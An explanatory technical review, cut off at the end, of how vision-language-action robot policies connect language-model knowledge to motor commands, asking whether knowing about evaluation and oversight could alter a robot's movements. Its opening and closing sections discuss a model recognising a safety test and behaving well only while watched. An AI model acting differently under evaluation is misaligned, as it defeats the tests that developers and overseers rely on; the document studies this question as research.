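# Whether what a robot's language model knows about oversight changes how the robot moves

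## What the question asks and how a language backbone is connected to a robot's motors

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Engineers usually build one from a vision-language model (VLM), a network that is trained on images and text and answers in text. Its training data covers, among much else, how people test, correct and switch off machines. It is an open question whether this material affects how the robot moves.

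Suppose the model behind a laboratory robot arm gives a correct definition when someone types "What is an evaluation?" Two researchers then evaluate the arm by setting out a cup and a plate, starting a timer, instructing the arm to put the cup on the plate, and recording a score. For the definition to alter the arm's path, the training that taught the network to move the arm must have left the definition intact. Something in the image or the instruction must link "evaluation" to this bench. That link must reach the part of the network that computes the motor commands, and the commands must differ from those for the same cup and plate outside an evaluation. Any of these steps can fail while the model still answers the typed question correctly.

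Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, ask this question because developers rely on tests before they release a system. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) describes how a language model that recognises a safety test could behave well during it and differently after release, so the test would not reveal the problem. A robot's behaviour is its movement, so a policy can move the robot differently under oversight only if its recognition of oversight affects its actions. Recognition alone would not make a robot dangerous. The worst cases the paper describes also require misaligned goals and an ability to plan far ahead, and its experiments tested neither.

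### From answering to moving

Before vision-language-action models (VLAs), roboticists mostly used language models as planners. The language model chose a step such as "pick up the sponge", and a separate controller with no knowledge from the web carried it out. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) trained the vision-language model (VLM) itself to produce the low-level commands, and called the result a VLA. The pretrained VLM inside a VLA is its backbone.

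Most of the robot training is imitation. People steer a robot through a task, and the network learns to give high probability to the action the person took, given the images and the instruction. If the people who recorded the arm's demonstrations steered it the same way whether or not anybody was keeping score, imitation doesn't directly train the policy to connect scoring with movement. Any effect of the definition would then have to generalise from pretraining.

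VLAs differ in how they turn the backbone's computation into motion. *Pure Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models*, a survey by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), separates models that generate actions step by step, like words in a sentence, from models that generate them by removing noise. The two families differ in how much of the network language and movement share.

### Actions as tokens

A language model writes text as a sequence of tokens, units drawn from a fixed vocabulary. RT-2 writes movements in the same vocabulary. Each action consists of a command to end or continue the episode, three numbers for the displacement of the robot's hand, three for its rotation and one for how far the gripper extends. Brohan and colleagues divide the range of each number into 256 equal bins and represent each bin with one token.

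Suppose the hand should move 2 cm to the right, and assume for this example that the permitted range for one step is −10 cm to +10 cm. Each of the 256 bins, numbered 0 to 255, is then 20/256 cm wide, or about 0.78 mm. The target is 12 cm above the bottom of the range, and 12/20 × 256 = 153.6, so it falls into bin 153 and the model outputs the token for 153. If the robot's software converts that token to the middle of its bin, the hand moves about 1.99 cm, a rounding error of less than a tenth of a millimetre.

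In one of the two backbones that Brohan and colleagues used, the token for bin 153 is the same token that the model uses for the number 153 in ordinary text. In the other, they overwrote the 256 least used tokens to represent the bins. Either way, one set of weights produces both the answers and the movements, and the resulting robot could identify objects using knowledge that was not in its robot data. During control, though, the software restricts the model's output to valid action tokens. RT-2 therefore cannot output a sentence in the middle of a reach saying that the situation looks like a test, and if knowledge about oversight has any effect there, it has to appear as a different choice of bin.

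### Actions from an action expert

Large models that write actions token by token are slow. The largest RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, ran at one to three commands a second. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), built for the robots of the company Physical Intelligence, instead attaches an action expert to a VLM of 3 billion parameters. The action expert is a separate module of about 300 million parameters that takes in the backbone's internal states and produces continuous actions. It produces 50 future actions at once, a "chunk", and can drive a robot at up to 50 commands a second.

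The expert learns by flow matching, a method for turning random noise into a sample of the wanted kind. Training starts from a chunk that a demonstrator produced, x_1, and a chunk of random numbers, x_0. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, write the mixture of the two as

x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + t x_1

where t is a number between 0 and 1. At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise and at t = 1 it is the demonstrated movement. As t grows, x_t travels along a straight line from one to the other, and its velocity along that line is x_1 − x_0. The expert sees the mixture, the value of t and the information o that comes from the backbone, and it has to predict the velocity. Its loss is

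L(θ) = E‖v_θ(x_t, t, o) − (x_1 − x_0)‖²

In words: take the velocity that the expert predicts, subtract the true one, square the length of the difference, and average over many demonstrations, noise samples and values of t. Training adjusts the weights θ to make this average small. With a single number in place of a chunk, let the demonstrated displacement be 2 cm, the noise −1 cm and t = 0.25. The mixture is then −0.25 cm, and the correct velocity is 3. (The π0 paper prints the target with the opposite sign, noise minus action, which does not fit its own rule for generating actions; the form above does.)

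When the robot runs, no demonstration exists. The software starts with a chunk of fresh noise and takes ten steps. At each step, the expert predicts a velocity and the software moves the chunk a tenth of the way along it. The camera images and the instruction enter this calculation only through o. For the same starting noise and joint positions, two situations lead to different movements only if they produce a different o and that difference changes the predicted velocity at some step. Because the noise varies between runs, the same scene can produce somewhat different paths, so a single changed path is no evidence that a fact changed it. An experimenter needs to do many runs or fix the noise.

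### How two experts read the backbone

Physical Intelligence's next model, π0.5, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 both connect a flow-matching expert to the backbone through attention, but in different ways. Attention is the operation by which one position in a network takes in information from other positions.

In *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), the backbone and the expert run side by side through 18 layers with separate weights and interact only in the attention step. The expert attends to the positions that hold the images, the text and the robot's joint state, but no position in the backbone attends to the expert. The expert therefore has access to whatever the backbone encodes about a test, while the backbone receives no information in that pass about the movement being computed.

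π0.5 also writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", before it moves. In the formulation of Black and colleagues, the action depends on the images, the joint state and this subtask, and no longer on the original prompt. For a robot run in this way, the sentence "You are being evaluated" in the prompt could change the movement only by changing the subtask, which a researcher can read. A scoring sheet on the table has a second route, because the expert also receives the images. Even the position of the observer matters: the model chooses its subtask from four cameras, one of them facing backwards, but computes the movement from the forward and wrist cameras alone. A person taking notes behind the robot would be visible only while it chooses what to do next.

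In its release post, NVIDIA (2026) describes GR00T N1.7 as a 3-billion-parameter model with the VLM Cosmos-Reason2-2B as its backbone and a 32-layer transformer as its expert. The expert's layers alternate between self-attention, in which the positions for the robot's state and actions exchange information, and cross-attention, in which those positions take in the backbone's output. Wulff and Cangelosi add that a mask lets the expert attend to the text only in every fourth layer, or eight of the 32. NVIDIA's post calls the backbone's output "high-level action tokens", a term that could make readers confuse this output with RT-2's bins. NVIDIA's *GR00T-H-N1.7*, the model card of a surgical version with the same architecture, instead describes vision and language embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode the images and the words.

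In both models, the expert gets information from the camera images and the instruction only through the backbone. If the backbone does not encode that the current run is a test, the expert cannot get that information elsewhere.

### Facts about oversight and where they come from

Declarative knowledge is the facts a model can state in words, as opposed to skills it shows only by acting. An oversight fact is about how people check, correct or stop the system. It can be general ("in an evaluation, people score how well a system performs") or particular ("this run is an evaluation").

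Someone can type such a fact into the prompt, so that it is part of the model's input while the model acts. This is the easiest case to study, because an experimenter can add or remove one sentence without changing the scene. The comparison still needs a control sentence about something irrelevant, since any unusual text in the instruction might disturb the movement.

The model can also learn the fact during pretraining or later training, which stores it in the weights. The model then has to use the fact even though the prompt doesn't mention it. Berglund and colleagues call this out-of-context reasoning and contrast it with learning from what the prompt contains. They describe it as a step from declarative to procedural knowledge, from having a description of what to do to doing it.

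The model may also infer the fact from clues in the scene, such as tape marks on the table, a person with a clipboard, or the same five objects put back in the same places after each attempt. It then has to rely on knowledge in its weights to interpret that fact. This source is the hardest to isolate in a robot because every clue also changes the camera image, which steers the arm anyway. A policy may reach differently in a laboratory just because the table is white, even if it has not inferred that it is being tested.

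### Four conditions between the fact and the movement

For an oversight fact to change a movement, four things have to hold.

1. The fact survives robot training. Teaching a backbone to produce actions changes the weights in which its facts are stored. The usual protection is co-training, which mixes robot data with image-and-text tasks. Brohan and colleagues did this for RT-2, and π0.5 kept web data in both of its training stages, in the later one expressly to preserve the model's semantic and visual abilities. But that web data consists of captions, questions about pictures and the locations of objects. It gives some reason to expect that the model still recognises a funnel, and much less reason to expect that it can still say what an evaluation is for. If the fact stands in the prompt, what has to survive is the ability to understand the sentence.

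2. The model applies the fact to the present scene. Berglund and colleagues illustrate the gap with an actor who has lost his memory. He reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine, and does nothing about it until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. A model can likewise hold a correct account of how people test robots without connecting it to the cup and plate in front of its cameras. Where a test looks exactly like ordinary use, no such connection is possible, however much the model knows.

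3. The fact reaches the layers that produce the action. The common tool here is the linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a piece of information can be read from a model's internal states. A researcher records the list of numbers h that a layer holds during many runs, labels each run "test" or "ordinary", and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for tests and negative otherwise. If the probe then sorts new runs correctly, the layer carries information that separates the two. The information need not be about testing. If every test took place in a laboratory and every ordinary run in a kitchen, the probe may have learned to tell the rooms apart. Nor does its success show that the model uses what the probe can read, and in some VLAs readable information about the task leaves the movement unchanged.

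4. The fact changes the action. Only an intervention can establish this: change the fact, or the internal state that carries it, hold the rest fixed and measure the movement. The size of an internal change is a poor guide to the result. When Wulff and Cangelosi reversed direction words in GR00T N1.7's instructions, "left" for "right" and so on, the estimated effect on the predicted action was among the largest of any change they made, although the overall pattern of internal states in the expert shifted comparatively little. They measured the error of single predictions against recorded demonstrations and did not run the robot, so the result shows that the words influence the computed action, and leaves open whether the arm would have gone to the correct side.

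## RT-2: web knowledge that selects what the robot reaches for

The claim that knowledge from the web can affect how a robot moves goes back to RT-2. In 2023, Brohan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their robot could move a cup to a company's logo or a can to a picture of a heart, although no robot demonstration included such a task. This is semantic transfer, in which a model controls a robot using knowledge that it learned from web images and text and that is missing from the robot data. If semantic transfer did not occur, there would be little reason to expect a model's knowledge of evaluations to affect how a robot moves.

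### Co-fine-tuning step by step

RT-2's robot data are demonstrations from 13 robots, recorded over 17 months in an office kitchen. Each demonstration is labeled with a short instruction that combines a verb, such as "pick" or "open", with one or more nouns, such as "7up can" or "drawer".

1. The researchers take a VLM with its pretrained weights. They used PaLI-X, in versions with 5 and 55 billion parameters, and PaLM-E, with 12 billion.
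2. They turn the demonstrations into questions and answers. A question contains a camera image and asks what action the robot should take to carry out the instruction. The answer is the string of action tokens for the movement the demonstrator made.
3. They mix these examples with the VLM's original training data: captions, questions about pictures, and documents in which images and text alternate. Robot examples make up about half of the mixture for PaLI-X and about two thirds for PaLM-E.
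4. They train the network on the mixture with one objective, predicting the next token.

Brohan and colleagues call this co-fine-tuning. It is co-training that starts from a finished VLM. With an even mixture, the quantity that training reduces is roughly

L(θ) = ½ L_robot(θ) + ½ L_web(θ)

where θ stands for the weights and each L is the average error on one kind of data. Suppose some change to the weights would lower the robot error by 0.02 and raise the web error by 0.05. On robot data alone this looks like an improvement. On the mixture the total rises by 0.015, so training tends to avoid the change, and whatever the network needs for captions and questions stays in place.

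The robot data in the training mixture shows how to move one object near another, and the web data connects pictures with words, but no robot example shows what to do with a logo. The tests check whether the network can combine the two kinds of data.

### Symbols, reasoning and people

Brohan and colleagues wrote 38 instructions that require knowledge absent from the robot data and ran each five times, for 190 trials per model. They compared two versions of RT-2 with two baselines trained on the same robot data. One baseline, RT-1, is a 35-million-parameter policy with no VLM pretraining. The other uses pretrained visual features from VC-1, which the researchers fed into an RT-1 network together with an encoding of the instruction. They tested all four models one after another under the same conditions.

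| Test | Example instruction | Trials per model | VC-1 | RT-1 | RT-2 (PaLM-E, 12B) | RT-2 (PaLI-X, 55B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | "move coke can near 3" | 50 | 11% | 16% | 36% | 82% |
| Reasoning | "pick a healthy drink" | 110 | 10% | 16% | 43% | 46% |
| Person recognition | "move coke can to person with glasses" | 30 | 13% | 20% | 43% | 53% |
| Average of the three | | 190 | 11% | 17% | 40% | 60% |

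The baselines' scores show roughly how well a policy can do without the relevant knowledge. On the five nutrition instructions, RT-1 succeeded in 8 of 25 trials and the larger RT-2 in 12. A robot that grabs any snack will sometimes grab the healthy one. On the logo instructions, RT-1 never succeeded and the larger RT-2 succeeded in 13 of 25 trials, so the logo results are much better evidence for transfer than the nutrition results. Some differences between the two RT-2 versions rest on very few trials. The smaller version scored higher on arithmetic, 35% to 25%, which the researchers attribute to its pretraining data, but the difference is seven successes against five in 20 trials.

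On tasks from the robot data, RT-1 succeeded in 92% of trials and the two versions of RT-2 in 91% and 93%, so web pretraining made no visible difference. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, both versions of RT-2 averaged 62%, while RT-1 averaged 32%.

### From "a search engine" to a displacement of the hand

One of the logo instructions was "move cup to a search engine", and others used the names Google, Android and YouTube. Suppose the Google logo lies to the left of the cup and the YouTube logo to the right (the layout and distances are invented).

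The fact that Google is a search engine makes no difference at first, because the hand has to travel to the cup and close the gripper whichever logo the instruction means. Then the network receives an image with the cup in the gripper, along with the same instruction. Its robot data contain nothing about search engines, but its web data have taught it to connect the logo with the name Google and the name with the phrase "search engine". If the network can use that connection while it computes an action, it outputs a displacement to the left, toward the Google logo. On the scale of −10 cm to +10 cm from the earlier example, 2 cm to the left is bin 102 and 2 cm to the right is bin 153, so at this step the fact about Google determines which of those two tokens the network outputs.

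After the robot moves, the camera takes a new image and the calculation repeats. Each small movement resembles what demonstrators did when they moved a can near an apple. Brohan and colleagues measured only where the objects ended up and did not observe what happened inside the network, so the chain from logo to name to phrase is a plausible interpretation.

### Size, recipe and a written plan

The 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2 is more than a thousand times larger than RT-1, so size rather than web pretraining might explain the difference. Brohan and colleagues therefore trained the 5-billion-parameter version from random weights on robot data alone. It averaged 9% success on unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. With pretrained weights, the same network reached 42% after fine-tuning on robot data alone and 44% after co-fine-tuning. The 55-billion-parameter version reached 52%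 with fine-tuning and 62% with co-fine-tuning.

Size without pretraining clearly did not help here, since even the tiny RT-1 did better than 9%. The benefit of keeping web data in the training mixture is less clear than the averages suggest. In the smaller model, co-fine-tuning raised success with the easier unfamiliar objects from 24% to 60% but lowered it with the harder backgrounds from 50% to 29%. The researchers attribute the overall gain to web data keeping the network from forgetting concepts. They did not run these comparisons on the logo, symbol and person instructions, which would have tested that explanation most directly.

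Brohan and colleagues also trained the PaLM-E version of RT-2 for a few hundred more steps on examples that contain a short plan. Given "I'm hungry", this model first writes "pick rxbar chocolate" and then the action tokens. In other examples it chose a rock as an improvised hammer and an energy drink for someone tired. The model uses web knowledge to write the plan, and the movement then follows a phrase much like those in the demonstrations. The paper gives examples of these results but no success rates.

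Later experiments tested whether such text affects how the arm moves. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) used DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes out its reasoning before acting. Corrupting the instruction lowered success. Then replacing the policy's reasoning with the text it had written for the clean instruction raised success by 47.8 percentage points on a set of simulated tasks in which only language determines the goal. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes the finding in more detail: the actions were sensitive to the objects named in the reasoning, but not to spatial terms or the order of the steps. That fits RT-2, where the decisive part of the plan is also the name of an object. A correct plan still doesn't guarantee the result, and *Do What You Say* (2025) defines a "faithfulness gap" for cases in which the physical outcome of a robot's actions doesn't match its written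 plan.

### The movements came from the demonstrations

Brohan and colleagues report that the web data gave the robot no new movements, but the model learned to apply the skills in the robot data to new things. They think the robot gained no new skills because the demonstrations covered too few kinds of skill. RT-2 did poorly at grasping objects by a particular part, such as the handle, and at wiping with a towel, using tools and folding. In the improvised hammer example, picking up the rock applies a demonstrated skill to an unusual object, while hammering with it would be a new skill.

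In a second setup, where a robot pushes objects around a table, the robot reached the correct object but failed to control it. A pen rolled off the table, and a banana was hard to push because its centre of mass was far from the point of contact. The model had identified both objects correctly, but its robot data for this setup covered only a small set of blocks.

In RT-2's successes, then, the web fact chose the object or the place, and the demonstrations supplied the movement.

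### How often the right choice becomes a finished task

A single success rate doesn't distinguish a robot that goes to the wrong logo from one that drops the cup on the way to the right logo. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured choice and execution separately in *From Intention to Execution*. Their test suite, INT-ACT, has 50 simulated tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and each model attempts every task 72 times. A trial counts as a correct intention if the gripper comes within a small radius of the right object at any point. They also measured whether the robot grasped that object and whether it finished the task.

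Fang and colleagues found that most VLM-based policies showed the correct intention, meaning they moved to the right object, in 80 to 100% of trials, but succeeded at the task far less often. A version of π0 fine-tuned on the suite's robot dataset averaged 84.5% for intention, 54.4% for grasping and 30.4% for success. Another version, which started from the pretrained VLM and was trained on that dataset alone, reached 89.5%, 66.7% and 48.9%. Octo, which is not built on a VLM, moved to the right object in only 31.5% or 41.5% of trials, depending on its size.

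But these intention scores overstate how much knowledge the policies have. The suite's basic scenes contain only the object to pick up and the one to put it on, so a policy could ignore half the instruction and still approach the right object. Choosing correctly requires a fact about the object only when the instruction describes it indirectly, for example as a rabbit's favourite vegetable, and the table holds other plausible choices. The suite includes indirect descriptions and extra objects, separately and together.

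| Policy | Intention: extra objects, plain name | Intention: indirect description, no extra objects | Intention: both | Success: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, fine-tuned | 82.9% | 89.5% | 38.9% | 10.6% |
| π0, from the VLM | 84.7% | 93.7% | 55.0% | 14.7% |
| Magma | 83.6% | 87.1% | 55.6% | 13.1% |
| SpatialVLA | 61.8% | 90.5% | 50.8% | 7.5% |

When Fang and colleagues described the carrot by reference to a rabbit and also put a toy rabbit on the table, attempts to take a wrong object rose sharply. π0's underlying VLM had shown considerable understanding of such instructions when the researchers posed them as questions. Magma's developers trained it on both image-and-text tasks and robot data, much as RT-2's did, but it chose the right object no more often than the version of π0 trained from the VLM on robot data alone. These policies use commonsense facts to select objects much less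 reliably than the headline range of 80 to 100% suggests.

Choice and execution are also less separate than RT-2's results suggest. When the object to pick up stayed the same but the object to put it on changed, the rate of successful grasps changed by up to 40%, although the grasp should have been the same. A clumsier grasp in front of an inspector would therefore not be enough to show that knowing about inspection affected the movement.

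### Whether a more knowledgeable backbone moves better

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used nine VLMs to test whether those that answer more questions correctly make better robot policies, as one might expect if web knowledge helps control. They gave each VLM the same small output module, which added less than 1% to its parameters, trained all the weights on the same robot data, and ran the policies in three simulators. They then compared each policy's performance with its VLM's score for general ability, which for most models came from a broad set of question-answering tests.

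The Pearson correlation r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Zhang and colleagues found r = 0.839 in the simulator Calvin, −0.358 in SimplerEnv and −0.194 in Libero, so general ability accounted for about 70%, 13% and 4% of the variation between backbones, respectively. With nine models, the two negative values are too small to distinguish from zero, and the researchers had to approximate general ability from narrower tests for three of the nine. KosMos-2, the smallest backbone, came last in Calvin and first in SimplerEnv.

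Pretraining itself mattered a great deal. In Calvin, where a policy attempts up to five tasks in a row, one backbone completed 3.9 on average with its pretrained weights and 1.4 when training started from random ones. Much of the benefit seems to depend on vision. When Zhang and colleagues froze the image encoder so that robot training could not change it, the same backbone averaged 2.9 tasks. Freezing the table of word embeddings changed almost nothing. They conclude that vision limits these policies more than language does, but on the language side they froze only the embeddings, not the language model that processes them. Their tasks also require little factual knowledge. In SimplerEnv, the robot picks up a carrot, an eggplant or a spoon, or stacks a cube. The results therefore don't contradict RT-2's claim about logos, but they show that a backbone's good answers, including good answers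 about evaluations, are weak evidence about how the robot will move.

Tests of larger models, including tests on real robots, give mixed results. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compares three backbones and finds that larger ones do not consistently perform better; PaliGemma2 was the only one with any success at folding a shirt. In *ScaleVLA* (2026), Yu, Liu and colleagues froze backbones of 2 to 552 billion parameters and trained the same action expert on each. On simulated tasks with altered objects and surroundings, the largest scored 45.1% and none of the others scored above 31.3%. But a 32-billion-parameter model did worse than a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family, and the largest comes from a different family with a different architecture, so its advantage may not be due to size.

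ScaleVLA also suggests that knowing what to reach for and knowing how to move are not fully separate. When a real robot had to plug in a charger, it succeeded in 9 of 10 trials with the largest backbone and in 4 of 10 with a 2-billion-parameter backbone. The larger backbone mostly improved how the robot aligned and inserted the plug, and barely improved reaching or grasping. The action expert started from random weights, so it still learned the movement from demonstrations, but better representations from the backbone seem to have helped it carry the movement out.

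Robot training cannot erase a fact from the backbone, because the backbone is frozen. However, the action expert receives its input after the first 20 of the network's 40 layers, and the rest never run. If the backbone represents a scene as a likely test only in its later layers, the expert cannot use that information. Yu and colleagues did not examine which layers form such representations.

RT-2 depends on demonstrations because of how it was built, and not every robot that runs on a VLM shares this dependence. In *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control*, Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026) let general models operate an arm through written commands such as "move" or "rotate", which a motion planner carries out. The models had no robot training, so each is a language-model controller. With one demonstration in the prompt, success on 50 simulated tasks ranged from 14.4% for the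 weakest model to 73.6% for GPT-6 Astra. With a real arm and no demonstration, Gemini 3.8 Flash put a block in a basket in 9 of 10 trials, stacked blocks in 5 of 10 and never folded a cloth neatly. General ability matters more here than in RT-2, perhaps because the model reasons in words before each command and leaves the path details to the planner. When Guo and colleagues removed the reasoning, success in a simulated test without demonstrations fell from 47.0% to 34.8%.

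### From logos to facts about oversight

None of these experiments involved a fact about oversight, so both the case for transfer and the case against it are inferences.

The case for transfer is that RT-2 had no demonstrations of taking a can to a person with glasses, yet each version followed such instructions in 8 of 15 trials. Web images and captions also include people with clipboards, score sheets and red stop buttons. Given an instruction like "move the can to the person keeping score", the robot would use a fact about oversight to choose a place, as RT-2 did with the fact about search engines. It would need no new movement, and there is no obvious reason why transfer should work for glasses and fail for a clipboard. When a network uses the same weights for language and action, the information that someone is keeping score could in principle influence any action token.

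The main reason to doubt that knowledge of oversight changes how RT-2 moves is that "this is an evaluation" names no object or place. Without an instruction that asks for it, this fact could matter only by changing whether or how the robot acts, making it wait, stop, slow down or keep farther from a person's hand. RT-2 can physically do some of this, since its actions include small displacements and a command to end the episode, though that command is meant to signal that the task is complete. The robot data contain many pairs of instructions in which a different noun leads the arm to a different place, so the network has learned that the noun determines where the arm goes, and web knowledge can supply the meaning of a new noun. The data contain no comparable pattern for facts about oversight, unless demonstrators moved differently when someone was watching or scoring.

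## Act2Answer: whether facts survive robot training and can be answered with a movement

RT-2's logo results come from one family of models, and its developers kept web data in the training mixture. Many other VLAs train almost entirely on robot data, and it is unclear how much knowledge their backbones retain. Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) tested seven VLAs on twelve kinds of knowledge in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*. In their test suite, Act2Answer, two pictures lie on a simulated table, and the robot arm answers a question by putting a cube on one of them.

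### A question answered with a cube

Act2Answer's questions come from five existing VLM benchmarks. A language model rewrote each question as a short instruction with two possible answers, and people checked and edited the rewrites. Typical instructions are "Put the cube on the more smiling person" and "Put the cube on the picture of sheep". Every episode needs the same simple movement, so a wrong answer is less likely to come from clumsiness than in an ordinary manipulation test.

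The suite contains 1,720 questions, each run twice with the pictures swapped the second time, for a total of 3,440 episodes. On questions about symmetry, a policy called SpatialVLA scored 90% in one arrangement and 0% in the other. Its average of 45% is what one would expect from a policy that favours one side of the table. Without the swap, it could have scored 90% and appeared to understand symmetry.

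Let p_i be the place where the cube ends up in episode i, and c_i the centre of the correct picture. The success rate over N episodes is

SR = (1/N) Σ 1(‖p_i − c_i‖ ≤ ε)

The term in the sum is 1 if the cube lies within a distance ε of the correct picture and 0 otherwise, so SR is the share of episodes with the right answer.

A policy that knows nothing relevant, but always puts the cube on one of the pictures, will be right about half the time. Its score varies around 50% by chance, and 95% of such scores fall within a margin of

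Δ = 1.96 × √(0.25/N)

Eleven of the twelve categories have 300 episodes each. For these, 0.25/300 is about 0.00083, its square root is about 0.0289, and the margin Δ is about 0.057, so scores from 44.3% to 55.7% are compatible with guessing. The celebrity category has only 140 episodes, so its margin is 8.3 points. Because the two versions of a question are not independent, Kachaev and colleagues also calculate a stricter margin of 8 points from the 150 questions in a typical category.

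A score near 50% is weaker evidence of ignorance than it looks, because a cube that misses both pictures counts as a failure. A policy that missed both pictures in 20% of episodes and chose correctly in 62.5% of the others would score 50% despite having some usable knowledge.

### Most policies can act on colour and little else

The table gives the success rates of six VLAs. It leaves out the seventh, SmolVLA, for which the researchers tabulate only linear-probe results. The second column is for Prismatic, which answered in text and is the VLM that OpenVLA's developers started from. The last row gives simple means of the twelve scores.

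| Category | Prismatic (text) | OpenVLA | π0 | SpatialVLA | InternVLA-M1 | Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 96% | 89% | 86% | 87% | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| Shape | 85% | 64% | 49% | 83% | 66% | 82% | 81% |
| Symmetry | 67% | 45% | 46% | 45% | 43% | 58% | 37% |
| Attribute | 59% | 51% | 50% | 48% | 49% | 52% | 63% |
| State | 61% | 49% | 48% | 50% | 53% | 50% | 59% |
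| Counting | 52% | 48% | 50% | 52% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| Time | 96% | 49% | 48% | 46% | 49% | 52% | 77% |
| Emotion | 82% | 48% | 51% | 47% | 53% | 63% | 72% |
| Public information | 75% | 49% | 46% | 51% | 54% | 64% | 88% |
| Traffic | 76% | 46% | 48% | 57% | 53% | 57% | 80% |
| Celebrity | 99% | 50% | 38% | 55% | 52% | 68% | 94% |
| Living world | 82% | 52% | 45% | 49% | 58% | 56% | 77% |
| Average | 77.5% | 53.3% | 50.4% | 55.8% | 55.7% | 61.8% | 72.3% |

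All six policies can act on colour, and most can act on shape. Beyond colour and shape, OpenVLA and π0 never score above the range expected from guessing. Magma is the clear exception, scoring above chance in ten categories and putting the cube on the right celebrity in 94% of episodes.

Some of the smaller differences are doubtful. Kachaev and colleagues count SpatialVLA's 55% on celebrities as a gain, although it is well within their own margin for that category. They write that no VLA beats chance on symmetry, but Xiaomi's policy scored 58%, which is above the ordinary margin and at the edge of the stricter one. Poor counting scores don't show that robot training destroyed anything, because the best of the nine VLMs in the study reached only 65%.

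Of the twelve categories, emotion, public information and traffic come closest to knowledge about oversight. The researchers class emotion as social knowledge and the other two as normative knowledge, which they say also includes safety rules, institutional rules and the obligations of particular roles. Their questions are much narrower, mainly covering facial expressions and common signs. None of the categories concerns evaluation or correction.

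Someone could add a question such as "Put the cube on the person who is scoring the robot". This would test only whether the robot can use the fact to choose a target, as would the imagined instruction to move a can to the person keeping score. Similarly, a robot that puts a cube on the picture of a traffic sign has identified the sign but hasn't had to obey it.

### How much of the gap is lost knowledge

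To find out what the VLMs knew before robot training, Kachaev and colleagues showed them the first camera image of each episode and asked which side the correct picture was on. They report that VLMs beat the corresponding VLAs by roughly 20 to 40 points in most areas. The average difference between Prismatic and OpenVLA is 24 points, but it is 49 points for celebrities, 47 for telling the time and only 7 for colour.

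The same comparison is unreliable for π0. Its source model, PaliGemma, scored between 47% and 53% in every category, including 47% on colour, where π0 scored 86%. PaliGemma could probably tell colours apart but could not handle this form of question, in which case its scores don't measure what it knew. Wording affects stronger models too. When the researchers replaced "Do you see" with "Put cube on", Qwen3-8B's score fell from 86% to 55% on emotion, although it stayed at 100% on celebrities. Part of the gap therefore comes from the test's format.

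The researchers also measured what knowledge remains by training a linear probe on each layer of a VLA to predict which side the correct picture was on. They did this for attribute, state, emotion and counting. The probes were most accurate in the middle layers of the backbone and less accurate towards its last layers, where they were often close to chance.

Kachaev and colleagues then compared the best probe in the backbone with the best probe in the part that produces the action. For π0, their accuracy averaged 65.0% and 55.4% across tasks. These are 15.0 and 5.4 points above the 50% expected from guessing, so about 36% of the readable signal remained. For Magma, 87% remained.

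But OpenVLA kept 77%, and a probe on its action part identified the correct side in 64.6% of cases. In the same four categories, the robot chose correctly in only 49% of episodes on average. Some information about the answer reached the part that computes the movement but had no visible effect on the choice. The probe figures are probably slightly too high, because the best of many layers can score well partly by luck.

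### More robot data and less knowledge

Magma, Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 and InternVLA-M1 were co-trained, as RT-2 was. They average 63.3% across the twelve categories, while OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0, which were trained mostly on robot data, average 53.2%. This supports the idea that co-training preserves knowledge, but the models also differ in size, data and architecture. InternVLA-M1 does no better than SpatialVLA, so the co-trained models' advantage comes from Magma and Xiaomi-Robotics-R0.

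Kachaev and colleagues trained OpenVLA further on a small pick-and-place dataset with varied scenes and wording, but this gave no consistent benefit. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates demonstrations, scores fell in eleven of twelve categories and stayed the same in one. The colour score fell from 89% to 82%. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from success and failure, lowered scores by only about one point on average.

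Forgetting can't explain the whole drop after supervised fine-tuning. On telling the time, OpenVLA fell from 49% to 37%, but a policy that had only forgotten how to read a clock should still guess right half the time. OpenVLA must have missed both pictures more often or tended to choose the wrong one.

### Why learning to move can erase a fact

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. A VLM recognises a celebrity using weights that it also uses for many other computations. If it trains only on robot data, the same update that improves its grasping can erase its ability to recognise the celebrity.

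*Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the damage to the difference between robot data and the text and images on which the VLM trained. Many VLAs represent movements with tokens that the VLM would almost never have produced, so training has to change the weights a lot to make those tokens likely. Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025) reports that adding an action expert also causes damage. The action expert starts with untrained weights, and its training signal slows learning and damages what the backbone knows.

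A model can forget quickly during robot training. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) tracked a small VLM during ordinary imitation training. Within 10,000 training steps, the model lost 94% of its accuracy on GQA, a test with questions about objects, their attributes and their positions.

### Knowledge insulation

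The simplest way to protect the backbone's knowledge would be to freeze the backbone and train only the action expert. According to Physical Intelligence, this doesn't work for folding shirts, because a backbone that has never trained on robot data lacks the representations the expert needs. Knowledge insulation lets the backbone learn about movement without exposing it to the expert's errors.

1. During training, the software compares the expert's movement with the demonstrated one and calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which each weight should change to reduce the error.
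2. The gradient updates the expert's weights and stops at the border with the backbone.
3. The backbone learns the same demonstrations separately, by predicting compressed action tokens. It also trains on web data and on written robot plans.
4. When the robot runs, the expert produces the movement and the action tokens are no longer needed.

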